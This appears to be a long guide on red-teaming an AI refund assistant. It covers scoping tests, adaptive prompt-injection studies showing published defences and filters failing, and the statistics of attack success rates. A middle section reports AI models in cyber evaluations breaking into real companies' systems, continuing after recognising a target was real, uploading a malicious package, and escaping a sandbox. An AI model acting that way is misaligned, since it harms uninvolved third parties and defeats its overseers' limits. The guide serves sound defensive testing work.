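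The map should also include people. Allahbakhsh and colleagues regard human approval as a safeguard that can fail, particularly when the AI chooses what the person sees. If the clerk who approves refunds above $200 reads only the assistant's summary, an attacker who fools the assistant may also fool the clerk. A test that covers only the assistant would not show the retailer whether the clerk would catch the fraud.

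The attacker's goal should be an event that the testers either bring about or don't. "Obtain one refund on an ineligible order" is easy to test and judge, but one refund does not show how much a thief could take in a night. A goal of $2,000 in refunds in a day would also test any daily limit and whether the staff notice. According to NIST, a penetration test can reveal how well defenders detect and respond to attacks. To measure this fairly, the retailer should keep the test secret from the staff who watch for fraud, but make sure a manager can tell the testers from real thieves.

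### What the testers may know

Testers can start as strangers, customers or employees, or with complete knowledge of the system.

| Testers' position | Reason to choose it | What it leaves unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider with only the support address | Imitates a stranger who has bought nothing | Whether a customer with a real order could do more |
| Ordinary customer with one past order | Imitates the likeliest thief | Whether inside help or a leaked copy of the instructions would be enough |
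| Insider with a staff login | Covers a dishonest employee, or an outsider who steals a login | Whether the attack would work without the login |
| Full knowledge of the instructions, filters and code | Saves the testers from guessing, so their failure is stronger evidence | Whether an ordinary customer would ever find the same attack |

The retailer can mix these positions. Testers might read the instructions and filters while they devise their attacks, but send the attacks from an ordinary customer's account. This suits a short test, because a real thief may have months to learn by trial and error what the testers can read in an afternoon. The report of any successful attack then needs to state that the testers had this access, since "a customer could do this" is a stronger finding than "a customer who had read our instructions could do this". An attacker's strength depends on skill and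 effort as well as access.

### Scopes for the strongest attackers

European finance has formal rules for matching a test to a likely attacker. Article 26 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms that supervisors select to carry out threat-led penetration tests at least every three years on the live systems that support critical functions. TIBER-EU, the European Central Bank's framework for such tests, begins with research into who is likely to attack the firm and how those attackers work. A red team then imitates them without the firm's defenders knowing that a test is under way. The threat model is therefore based on evidence about real attackers rather than what the owner imagines. A retailer with a new kind of assistant may have little such evidence.

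Developers of the most advanced AI have no comparable standard, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Its scale of attackers includes OC3, persistent groups without state backing; OC4, leading institutions with cyber capabilities; and OC5, the best-resourced states. Companies already sell tests at OC3 and OC4, often at a high price, but none can fully imitate an OC5 attacker. Gekker and colleagues want written specifications for each level, covering the testers' expertise, team size, test length and the attacks that the owner must allow.

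For OC5, the specification would make up for testers being less capable than a state by giving them what a state could obtain for itself: staff credentials, the network access they would gain by exploiting an unknown flaw, physical access to the building and full knowledge of the system. Gekker and colleagues suggest, for example, fixing urgent flaws within two weeks and high-priority ones within four, with a retest to check each fix.

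Both DORA and this proposal start from a particular attacker, but DORA is binding law that supervisors enforce, while the OC5 specification does not yet exist. The proposal mainly concerns sabotage and the theft of secrets, especially a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so it would not help the retailer find out whether an email can trigger a refund. The retailer can still use the idea of giving testers extra access to make up for their limited time and skill.

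Three of the proposal's twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells red teaming to AI developers and, as the paper discloses, could profit if others adopt the paper's recommendations. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and workshop behind the paper's rankings, in which these specifications came second for cost-effectiveness. RAND, the research institute where several of the other authors work, had independent reviewers look for bias. The main argument, which does not depend on the ranking, is that owners often give red teams too little money or forbid the most realistic attacks, and that a vague specification lets them claim to have run a serious test anyway.

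### The live system or a copy

DORA requires testing on live systems because a copy always differs from the original in some way. A copy of the support assistant might have a stricter filter, fewer order records and nobody watching for fraud, and each difference is a reason to doubt the test's result. On the live system, testers face the actual safeguards and staff. But they may also see customers' private details, slow replies to other customers, or leave deceptive text in the assistant's memory, where it could affect later conversations.

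A copy of the assistant lets the testers attack as hard as they like and repeat each attack many times. The retailer could run most of the test on the copy, then try the successful attacks a few times on the live assistant, with a low limit on the money involved and a manager standing by. This would show whether those attacks also work on the live assistant, but it could miss attacks that the copy blocked and a weaker filter on the live system would let through.

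### Permission, stop conditions and the report

The rules of engagement turn these choices into an agreement. Sinha and colleagues describe them as a way to balance the interests of the two sides by setting limits that prevent accidental losses, protecting testers who act in good faith, and fixing who may disclose a flaw and when. Allahbakhsh and colleagues argue that the rules for an AI system must do more than list machines and accounts. The owner must also authorise attempts to change the system's behaviour, and state whether testers may plant instructions, alter documents that the AI reads, create fake support tickets or cause the AI to use its tools. Without that permission, careful testers will test only the servers.

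The retailer can give permission only for what it controls. The model probably runs on its developer's computers, the servers may belong to a hosting company, and a payment firm moves the money. Sinha and colleagues report that the usage policies of leading AI developers often do not protect security researchers who act in good faith. The retailer should therefore get written consent from every company whose systems the test will touch. If a company refuses, its component goes on the list of untested components.

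Stop conditions define when testers must halt and whom they must call. Sensible triggers include seeing a real customer's data, making a real payment, contacting any system not on the list, and finding signs of a real intruder. Strict conditions protect customers but can end the test before the testers have tried their best attacks, so the rules should also explain how to resume after a pause.

The two sides should also agree before the test on what the report will contain, including the evidence record, and who will receive it. Immediate warnings let the retailer stop a loss, but repairs made during the test change the system, so the results describe two different versions of it. If the testers work on a copy, the retailer can repair the live assistant at once and leave the copy unchanged until the test ends.

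Someone must also tell the model's developer about its flaws, and other developers may need to know. Sinha and colleagues describe a case in which researchers found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which fixed the flaw. Google later released models with the same flaw.

### When AI testers attacked real companies

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is the developer's own account of tests that reached companies which had never agreed to take part. To measure its Claude models' hacking skill, Anthropic had them try to break into fictional computers and find a hidden piece of information. Irregular, which also helped write *AI Security Priorities*, supplied the environment. The instructions described everything as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because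 of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations in all. In the most serious incident, the fictional target company shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company and attacked the real one. It obtained passwords and other credentials, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on.

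Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that such an upload would be unacceptable on the real internet, but it then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

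The isolation failed because nobody had verified it. According to Anthropic, carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests, or monitoring the logs live, would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. The earliest incident dates from April, but Anthropic began its review only on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed a break-out of its own. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests that day and notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the attacks.

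Authorisation was also inadequate, because the instructions set no limits on where the models could search and no one had asked the three organisations for permission. Anthropic thinks a clear list of permitted and forbidden systems would probably have kept the models off the internet. That is plausible, but Anthropic reports no test of it, and Opus 4.7 continued even after recognising a real system. The network therefore also has to block whatever the written rules forbid.

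Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, an interpretation that favours its product. Only the newest model stopped, but Anthropic cautions that three uncontrolled incidents cannot show that newer models behave better. It was discussing an outside review with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI.

In the OpenAI case, by contrast, the barrier was in place, but the models got through it. According to Anthropic, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to leave an isolated test environment, then entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An owner who uses a capable AI as a tester therefore needs someone to check the barrier before the test and watch it during the test.

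The retailer faces smaller versions of the same risks. Its copy of the assistant might email a real customer, or its refund tool might still have a working key to the payment system. Invented customers should have email addresses on a domain the retailer owns, so a stray reply cannot reach a stranger.

### A one-page scope for the support assistant

The scope below could have produced the retailer's rewritten claim. Like that claim, it is invented.

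| Item | Agreed terms |
|---|---|
| Decision | The head of customer service will decide whether the assistant may keep issuing refunds without approval. After one successful attack, a clerk will approve every refund until engineers fix the cause. |
| Outcome to protect | The refund tool never pays on an order that the refund policy makes ineligible. |
| Attacker and goal | A dishonest customer with an email address, one past order and no help from staff wants any payment on an ineligible order. |
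| Target | A copy of release 4.2, with the live system's model version, instructions, filters and refund tool, but invented orders and no real money. |
| Channels | Emails in English, and any order details that customers can write themselves. |
| Out of bounds | Images, other languages, staff accounts, the clerk, and every system that this page does not name. The website and hosting have a separate yearly test. |
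| Testers and time | Two testers from an outside firm work for 160 hours between 3 and 14 August 2026. They may not see the instructions or filters. |
| Permitted actions | Testers may send deceptive emails, including emails with hidden instructions, and may cause the assistant to use the refund tool. |
| Comparison | Retailer staff send 1,400 ordinary requests for ineligible refunds, to measure how often the assistant pays by mistake. |
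| Isolation | The copy cannot send emails or payments outside the test network. An engineer proves this before the first attack and watches the network logs throughout. |
| Permission | The retailer, the model's developer and the hosting company have all consented in writing. |
| Stop conditions | Testers halt at once if they see a real customer's data, reach an unlisted system or move real money. Either side can stop the test by phone at any hour. |
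| Report | Testers report each successful attack the same day. Engineers may repair the live system but leave the copy unchanged until 14 August. The evidence record follows within two weeks, and testers then retest each repair with new wording. |

The weakest part of this scope is that the testers may not try to fool the clerk, whom the retailer will rely on to catch bad refunds if the testers succeed. A few extra days with the clerk in scope would test that safeguard.

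Testing the website and hosting separately from the assistant could also leave the key to the payment system untested. The key is stored on the hosting, so the assistant's testers will leave it alone. The firm that tests the website may not look for it either, because its scope may mention only customer accounts. Someone at the retailer should compare the two scopes and assign the key to one of them.

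## Attacking with enough skill, access and effort

Suppose the retailer's testers had sent the support assistant 1,400 emails and won no refund. That result would be less reassuring if the dishonest customer in the threat model wrote better emails, knew more about the filters or kept trying for longer than the testers did, because that customer might still succeed.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) measured how much the attacker's skill matters. The researchers invented 100 scenarios in which a language model using software tools for someone read text planted by an attacker. The attack succeeded if the model then used a tool for an unrelated task the attacker had chosen, such as recording health readings when the user had asked it to book a tutor. A group of AI agents (language models that act through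 software tools) wrote the planted text, saw how the model responded, shared notes and tried again.

Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant of the seven models tested, withstood attack in all 100 scenarios when the attacking agents ran on any of three weaker Gemini models, with up to 150 tries per scenario. When the agents ran on Argon itself, it withstood attack in 87 scenarios with the same limit and in 66 with up to 320 tries, so a test using only the weaker models would have missed these failures.

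We can infer little about a finished product from these figures, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the Gemini models' usual defences and chose mostly harmless goals, which a model is less likely to refuse. In a smaller trial, they left the defences on for Gemini 3.6 Flash and used a different attacking model and 25 tries. The attacks succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios. The study's more useful finding is the gap between weak and strong attackers.

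Attackers also did better with more information. When the attacking agents could read Gemini 3.8 Flash's private reasoning, the number of scenarios in which it held out fell from 73 to 61. Experience from earlier attacks helped more. Agents running on Argon beat 3.8 Flash in 65 scenarios when they started each one with no record of earlier successes, and in 95 when they could keep a record. A thief who has already cheated other shops' assistants has such experience, so testers who lack it may be a poor substitute.

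### Replaying old attacks and inventing new ones

The easiest test is to replay attacks that have already worked on some system. This is static testing, because testers don't change the attacks in response to the system under test. An adaptive attack is one the attacker designs for a particular defence and revises after failures. Testers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attacks judged successful under a stated method of counting attempts. According to *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated testing, most published rates for prompt injection still come from fixed sets of attacks.

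*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven AI agents on 1,024 web-browsing tasks, using both static attacks and attacks that could be revised. The static attacks succeeded on between 0.5% and 4% of tasks, depending on the agent. When an attacker could revise them, with up to 64 attempts per task, success rose to between 31% and 95%. The static results were also a poor guide to which agents were safer. Static attacks beat Kimi K2 on 0.59% of tasks and Claude Sonnet 5 on 2.05%, but revised attacks beat Kimi K2 on 95% and Sonnet 5 on 31%.

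The attacker's goal also made a large difference. Revised attacks succeeded 41% of the time when they only had to change Sonnet 5's answer, but 8% when they had to change something in an application. Winning a refund is closer to the second kind, so the retailer should not use a success rate from a test of misleading answers.

A large collection of past attacks does not guarantee wide coverage. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a study of what such collections contain, describes one with 208,095 unique attacks on an email assistant. The attacks came from a public contest and are organised around four scenarios. The retailer could replay all of them and still learn nothing about a deceptive delivery note.

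Automated search is the usual next step. A program, often another language model, proposes an attack, scores the outcome and tries to improve it. The search can run without breaks, but it optimizes for the score, and a high score may not mean a real success. The attacking model may also refuse to try some attacks because its developer trained it to. Skilled people notice problems that the score misses, such as a gap between the refund policy and the way the clerk applies it, but they cost more and get tired.

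| Source of attacks | Cost | Coverage | Typical blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying known attacks | Lowest; a program can run thousands after every change | Flaws that someone has already found, often in other systems | New attacks, and anything peculiar to this system |
| Automated search | Computing time, plus an expert to set it up and check the successes | Many variations on each stated goal | Ideas the attacking model lacks or refuses to try; false successes that exploit the judge |
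| Skilled people | Highest per attempt | Unfamiliar tricks, and weaknesses in how the business works | Few repetitions; effort drifts towards whatever is easiest |
| People and search together | Highest in total | People find a method, and programs find out how far it extends | Whatever lies outside the testers' expertise or the agreed scope |

The retailer can probably afford the combination. Its testers could spend the first days attacking by hand, then use a program to vary the attacks that came closest to winning a refund.

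### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The researchers come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, and the paper is on the 2026 programme of USENIX Security, a computer security conference. The inventors of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

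The defences work in four ways. Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add wording to the model's input. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate filters. Data Sentinel and MELON run a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

Nasr and colleagues used four families of attack:

- Gradient-based attacks use a model's internal calculations to estimate which changes to the text would help, so they generally need access to the model's inner workings.
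- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for progress.
- Search keeps a pool of candidate attacks and has a language model improve the promising ones.
- Human attackers took part through an online contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

For each defence, they picked the attacks most likely to work instead of trying every family. They used the gradient-based attack only against RPO.

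The table below gives the attack success rates for seven of the defences on tasks from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for AI agents. The static test used one standard attack template, while the adaptive search could make up to 800 tries per task.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
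| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The GPT-5 Mini columns show how little a static test can reveal. The old template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so any product built on that model would have passed the static test. The adaptive search succeeded on 47% to 81% of the tasks.

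The other five defences did no better. Static attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded 2% of the time, and adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. Reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker got the model to do a different task from the one assigned, with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

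In one set of trials against MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time without details of how the defence worked and 95% of the time with them. Nasr and colleagues therefore want companies to give human testers full details of any defence in place. The retailer's testers could not see the instructions or filters, so an informed attacker might win more than their nine refunds.

At least one contest participant succeeded on each challenge, including the 29 scenarios that the search also attempted. The search succeeded on 69% of those 29. This comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Most individual entries failed. Against MELON, no more than 2.4% of submissions worked on any model. An owner who hires one tester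 for an afternoon should expect a result closer to that of a typical entry than to the crowd's combined result.

Nasr and colleagues warn that the numbers are not necessarily comparable across defences. They tested each defence with the method from its original paper, and these methods differ in tasks and in what counts as success. They also left out some tasks for Protect AI because the filter removed the information the attacker was trying to steal. They wanted to show that current tests are misleading, and the results are a poor basis for deciding which defence to buy.

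The study also left out defences in which the model settles its plan before it reads any untrusted text, so that the text cannot change which tools it uses. Most of the chosen attacks would have failed automatically against such a design, though it suits only a limited range of tasks. The study is strong evidence against defences that rely on a model or filter recognising an attack, but it provides much less evidence about a refund tool that checks eligibility in ordinary code.

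### More rounds against the same defence

Nasr and colleagues changed several things at once between the static and adaptive tests, including the attacks, the number of tries and the information available. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, isolated the number of tries. They wrote 21 scenarios, each with a fixed rule for success, and had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro take turns as attacker and defender in 945 contests. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see the earlier ones, while the defender started each round with no memory of the last.

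In the first round, attackers succeeded in 0% of contests against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. By round 15, they had succeeded in 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. The success rate was still rising when the contests ended, so even the round-15 figures depend on how many rounds Jain and colleagues chose to run.

Part of that rise could come from luck, since 15 attempts give an attacker more chances than one. To check, Jain and colleagues gave some attackers the same 15 attempts but hid the earlier results. On three scenarios, attackers who could see their history won 13 of 36 contests and those who could not won none, so learning from failure mattered far more than repetition in these scenarios.

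Feedback does not always help an attacker. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes early experiments in which an attacking model had ten turns to jailbreak Gemini and get past a monitor, with feedback after each turn. It did no better than it would have by repeating its first turn independently, and the researchers dropped the extra turns. A vendor can therefore run a test that looks adaptive even though the attacker learns nothing, and a comparison with independent repeats would show this.

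Using several different attackers also helps. The three models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks on each defender as the best single model did, though they had three times as many contests. Jain and colleagues ran an open competition in which every entrant used the same underlying model, yet success rates differed by 23 percentage points depending on the software entrants had built around it. Naming the attacking model is therefore not enough to describe an automated test.

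### When a limited attacker is the right standard

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a lot of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. In their view, a defence that an attacker can break by running a group of processors for 24 hours is not secure in the sense cryptographers use.

The retailer could fairly object that nobody will spend thousands of dollars on computing to win $200. It wants to keep fraud at a level it can afford, and a defence that makes fraud unprofitable would do that even if a determined laboratory could break it. But for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, one successful attack could be a catastrophe, so it makes sense to assume a very strong attacker.

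A limit on the attacker is defensible when the owner can enforce it and a successful attack does little damage. Suppose the assistant passes a customer to a clerk after five refused refund requests, and the refund tool pays out at most $2,000 a day. Testers can check that both limits work, so the owner doesn't have to rely on a guess that customers won't try that hard.

The limit would have to be fairly tight. In the AgentDojo experiments, successful adaptive searches typically needed between 13 and 110 tries, depending on the model and defence. A limit of 100 emails per customer would have allowed most of those successes. A real customer would probably need more tries, because the search received feedback that the retailer would never send, including some filters' confidence scores.

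Reuse weakens the argument from cost. A thief who spends $5,000 finding an email that works reliably can sell it to a hundred others, each of whom spends almost nothing. The threat model then has to describe the best attacker whose method might spread, not the typical buyer. Skill also becomes easier to obtain. In Kurakin and colleagues' study, the weaker models made no progress against Argon but a stronger one did, so a test that uses last year's attacking models may soon be out of date.

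For the support assistant, a dishonest customer with two weeks to spare is still a reasonable choice of attacker. But the one-page scope doesn't cover the testers' tools, and that customer could pay to use a language model to write and revise emails. The testers should have one too, and the published claim should include the name of the model they used.

### What Anthropic's system cards report

A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model, usually published when the model is released. Anthropic's 2026 cards give more detail on prompt injection than a single pass mark. VentureBeat reports that the February card for Claude Opus 4.6 separates the results by surface (the setting in which the model works), number of attempts, and whether extra safeguards were on.

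In a restricted coding environment, no attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in 200 attempts, even without safeguards. But when the model operated a computer through its ordinary windows and menus, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A vendor could truthfully quote either 0% or 78.6% from the same system card. Neither setting closely resembles an assistant that reads emails and issues refunds.

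Later cards report lower rates. On a prompt-injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The rate for Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, was 16.5%. No attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios in which Opus 5 worked in a web browser, a result The Decoder reported under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

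Readers can't tell from the number of attempts whether anyone adapted the attacks. Kurakin and colleagues describe recent scores from Gray Swan's contest as results for transfer attacks, which were devised earlier and reused on newer models. Fifteen attempts with old attacks are a much easier test than fifteen revisions of a new one. Attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded within 15 attempts 5.9% of the time on the Gray Swan benchmark, and 31% of the time in *BrowseSafe++*, where the attacker could revise its work up to 64 times. The tasks also differ, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap, but the lower figure is clearly not an upper limit on how often attacks can succeed.

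Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it includes, but also that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow certain malicious instructions. Anthropic released newer models in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so a buyer has to check that the card covers the model on offer. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic says that its newest models often suspect they are being tested, which makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

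### Retesting after a repair

Blocking the email that got the thief a refund does not fix the vulnerability, because the thief can reword it. Training on a collection of known attacks is a broader defense, but it can fail for the same reason, as it did for MetaSecAlign.

A fix can also remove one weakness and leave another unchanged. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the defenders' instructions, telling them to trust the original task over later additions that contradicted it. Successful attacks fell from 110 of 270 contests to 70 across six scenarios, and from 23 of 90 to none in the two scenarios where attackers faked authority. In a scenario about protecting a password, attackers won 18 of 45 contests both before and after the change. Anyone who retested only the faked-authority scenarios would have missed the remaining weakness.

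Software engineers usually guard against old faults with a regression suite, a set of tests for past failures that they rerun after every change. The retailer should keep one for its assistant, made up of attacks that once worked, because an update to the model or a filter can bring an old flaw back. But if every attack in the suite fails, the retailer knows only that those attacks failed on that run.

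An attack that worked once can fail on replay even without a repair. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attacks three times each against the same unrepaired model, and only 67% of the replays succeeded. So if the retailer blocks a method, replays the email that had worked once and sees it fail, the repair may have done nothing. Engineers should first replay the email several times on the unrepaired copy to see how often it works, then do the same on the repaired one.

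Old attacks are even less informative after a change of model. When Jain and colleagues replayed the same 62 attacks against the two models that those attacks had not originally beaten, only 12% of the trials succeeded. A retailer that switched model suppliers would probably see most of the attacks in its regression suite fail, and might conclude that the new model was resistant to attack even though nobody had tested that.

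Each repair therefore needs a new adaptive test, by testers who know what the engineers changed and have enough time to look for a way around it. The retailer's scope requires them to retest each repair "with new wording", which is better than replaying the original email but still assumes that the thief will use the same method. A stronger rule would reserve, say, 40 hours for attacking the repaired copy by any permitted means, under the original definition of success. Any new email that obtains a refund should then be added to the regression suite.

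The retest should also include honest customers, because a filter that blocks nearly everything will look very secure. In Nasr and colleagues' comparison, PIGuard gave the best result for Gemini 2.5 Pro, limiting adaptive attacks to a 71% success rate, but the share of ordinary tasks the system completed fell from 74% to 39%. The retailer's staff could send the repaired assistant a few hundred valid refund requests and count how many it wrongly turns down.

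## Calculating what the results support

Suppose the retailer repairs its support assistant, and testers then send the repaired copy 300 deceptive emails without winning a refund. The measured success rate is 0%, but an assistant that pays out once every few hundred emails could easily produce the same result. Probability theory can give an upper bound on the true rate, but the bound depends on assumptions about how the testers chose their attacks, and many real tests don't meet them.

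### When every attack fails

Let p be the chance that a single email wins a refund. If p is the same for every email, and the result of one email doesn't affect the next, then n emails all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this probability down to 5%:

> upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

After 300 failed attacks in a row, the upper bound on the success rate is 1%. An assistant that paid on 1% of deceptive emails would have only about a one in twenty chance of receiving 300 of them without paying. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failed attacks in a row. Some reports use a two-sided interval, which replaces 0.05 with 0.025 and gives a bound of about 3.7/n for n failed attacks, so a report should name its method.

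By this formula, Opus 5's clean result in 129 browser scenarios, which The Decoder reported, is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3%. This bound applies only to scenarios like those tested. Anthropic also used 129 web environments for the earlier Opus 4.8 and, according to VentureBeat, had kept them out of the model's training, which might otherwise have improved its results.

The bootstrap, a common way of calculating uncertainty, doesn't work when there are no successes. It redraws many samples from the observed results and records how much the success rate varies. If every result is a failure, every redrawn sample contains only failures, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, points out such an interval among its own results and gives the exact upper bound of 3.6%.

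Hidden retries also invalidate the bound. If the true rate is 1%, one batch of 300 emails has about a 5% chance of containing no successes. A retailer that ran ten batches and published only the best would have a 40% chance of finding at least one such batch (1 − 0.95^10).

A good test is unlikely to meet the assumption of a constant chance, because skilled testers learn from each refusal and their later emails should be better. The retailer could instead count each tester's whole two-week campaign as one attempt. Two failed campaigns give an upper bound of 78%, so the retailer would still know very little about how often such a campaign would succeed. It would need 59 failed campaigns to lower the bound to 5%. Few companies can afford that, which is one reason to report the testers' skill and effort as well as a percentage.

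When some attacks succeed, the success rate should be reported with a range. For the nine refunds from 1,400 emails in the retailer's original claim, the exact 95% interval is about 0.3% to 1.2%, again assuming independent attempts. Suppose two of the 1,400 ordinary requests in the comparison also won refunds by mistake. If deception made no difference, each of the 11 refunds would be equally likely to come from either group, and nine or more would come from the deceptive emails about 3% of the time. This is fairly good but not overwhelming evidence that deception helped.

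### From one attempt to many

A thief can try more than once. With the same assumptions, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

> success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1%, a thief who sends 100 emails has a 63% chance of getting at least one refund. The clean test of 300 emails allowed p to be as high as 1%, so it can't rule this out. To show that a thief who sends 100 emails has less than a 5% chance of a refund, the testers would need about 5,800 failed attempts in a row.

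The formula can also exaggerate the danger, because an average of 1% can arise in different ways. Every scenario might have a 1% chance of failing on each attempt. Or 1% of scenarios might fail every time, perhaps those involving one badly written rule about gift cards, while the rest never fail. Testing each scenario once gives the same failure rate in both cases, but repeated attempts help the attacker only in the first.

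Real systems tend to fall between the two. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a strong attack's success rates for three different numbers of attempts. The table compares these rates with the formula's predictions, which are based on the first rate.

| Case | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance in every scenario | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
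| 1% of scenarios always fail | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Opus 4.5, predicted from one attempt | 4.7% | 38% | 99% |
| Opus 4.5, measured | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% |

The measured rate at 100 attempts is far below the prediction, probably because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for this by giving each harmful request its own chance of success. They describe the spread of those chances with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. After n attempts on each request, they predict the result for a larger number N:

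> success within N ≈ 1 − (1 − success within n) × (n/N)^α

The more requests have a chance close to zero, the smaller α is and the more slowly the success rate rises. The last two measured rates for Opus 4.5 imply an α of about 0.25, so each tenfold increase in attempts would leave 56% of the remaining scenarios unbroken. At 1,000 attempts, the success rate would be about 79%. This is only a rough illustration from two points, whereas Feng and colleagues fit the curve to the number of successes on each request. In their experiments, their method used 100 attempts per request to predict the rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

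The ranking of two attacks can also reverse as the number of attempts grows. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini had a lower success rate than another after one attempt but a higher one after fifteen, so a defender who compared only single-attempt rates would have misjudged which was the greater threat.

Extrapolation is weakest for scenarios where nothing has worked yet. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, many harmful requests never succeeded in 100 tries, while others succeeded almost every time. The single beta curve fitted these results badly, even after the researchers allowed for a separate group of requests that could never succeed. After 100 failures, a tester can't tell whether a request will never work or works once in 10,000 tries, but the forecast for a patient attacker depends on how many requests of each kind there are.

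"Success within k attempts" is ambiguous. *The Great Pretender* (2026) distinguishes attacks that succeed at least once in k attempts from those that succeed all k times, because researchers may call either figure an attack success rate. An email that works half the time has a 99.9% chance of working at least once in ten attempts but a 0.1% chance of working all ten times. The first figure matters when a thief wants only one refund, and the second when someone wants to sell a reliable attack.

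### Counting near-copies

Three hundred emails provide less information than the formula suggests if the testers made them from a few templates. Suppose there are ten templates, each with 30 versions that differ only in the name, the product and the order number. If one version fails, the other 29 will probably fail as well. Statisticians estimate the loss with a correlation, r, which is 0 if versions of a template are no more alike in their results than any other emails, and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. With m versions of each template, the effective number of attempts is:

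> effective attempts = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 emails count as about 19 independent emails. Putting 19 into the formula for zero successes raises the upper bound from 1% to about 14%.

| Assumed correlation | Effective attempts | Upper bound after no successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

The testers can't calculate the correlation from a test in which every attempt failed, because the results don't vary. They have to use a value from an earlier test that had some successes, or show the bound for several values, as the table does. Writing more templates usually helps more than sending more versions of the same ones. With a correlation of 0.5, a million versions of the same ten templates would count as only about 20 independent attempts.

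Developers' tests can also involve many attempts in few environments. Anthropic published success rates for an automated attacker that was allowed up to 100 attempts in each browser environment, and each rate was based on about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. If the attacker used all its attempts, each rate covers only 22 to 32 environments. That may be enough to compare defences in those environments, but it is a small sample of the web.

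### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

The payment log can't show how often a deceptive email gets the assistant to promise a forbidden refund in writing. Suppose the retailer has a language model check 1,000 replies for such promises, and it flags 40, or 4%.

The judge's sensitivity, Se, is the share of real successes that it flags. Its specificity, Sp, is the share of failed attacks that it correctly leaves alone. If the true success rate is p, the judge flags a share q:

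> q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

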